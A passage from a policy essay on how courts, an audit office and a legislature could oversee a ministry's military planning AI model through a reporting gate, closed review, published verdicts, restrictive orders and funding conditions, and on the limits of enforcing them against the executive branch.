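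Even with the verdict, the lawmakers can't dispute details, such as whether the reference value was right. Closed review can partly solve this. The surveillance court appointed outside advisers, called amici curiae, in connection with its 2025 ruling, to assess how the government's reading of the law would affect its procedures. A judge could similarly appoint a cleared engineer to argue against the ministry's technical account. This is worse than an open trial, because the lawmakers can't tell the engineer which claims in a secret document are false, but it is much better than hearing only the ministry.

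Publication shouldn't depend on the agency under scrutiny. ODNI consulted the FBI, the NSA and other agencies on redactions before releasing the 2025 opinion in September, about six months after the court issued it. The court's 2026 ruling was still overdue in late November. The gate's statute could declare in advance that verdicts are unclassified. If the time of a failure might reveal a military operation, the judge could delay publication for a fixed period, while the audit office and the relevant committee received the result immediately.

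### After a failed check

If a repeated request also fails, the ministry might have an hour to explain. Until it explains, officials should get paper approvals for listed orders and send copies to the court.

If the explanation is poor, the judge can limit what the ministry does with the model. An order like the surveillance court's in 2009, which restricted the NSA's program without ending it, could stop the planning model from sending troops into the capital while leaving it available for air defense. The threat of such an order is more credible than a threat to shut down the whole system, which a judge would hesitate to carry out during a war.

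Congress can make funding depend on the same condition. An annual bill could forbid spending on the model's domestic functions if ten days pass without a valid report. Congress could write the test for restoring the funding into the law, but under *Chadha* it couldn't leave that decision to a committee.

None of this forces the executive branch to send a report. An official can unplug the server, and the audit office has no force of its own to restore it. In the United States, even the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. A court can hold officials in contempt, and Congress can withhold funds or impeach, but these remedies take days or months and depend on people in the executive branch choosing to obey.

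The overseer does get an early and precise warning. At 2:10 a.m., the audit office could tell the court, the legislature and army commanders that the gate had sent no valid report since 1:00. A commander who received an order at 2:14 would then have reason to ask for the approvals on paper, much as Colonel Kim asked for the purpose of a flight. A commander who supported the minister could ignore the warning, but couldn't later claim to have assumed that the gate was on.
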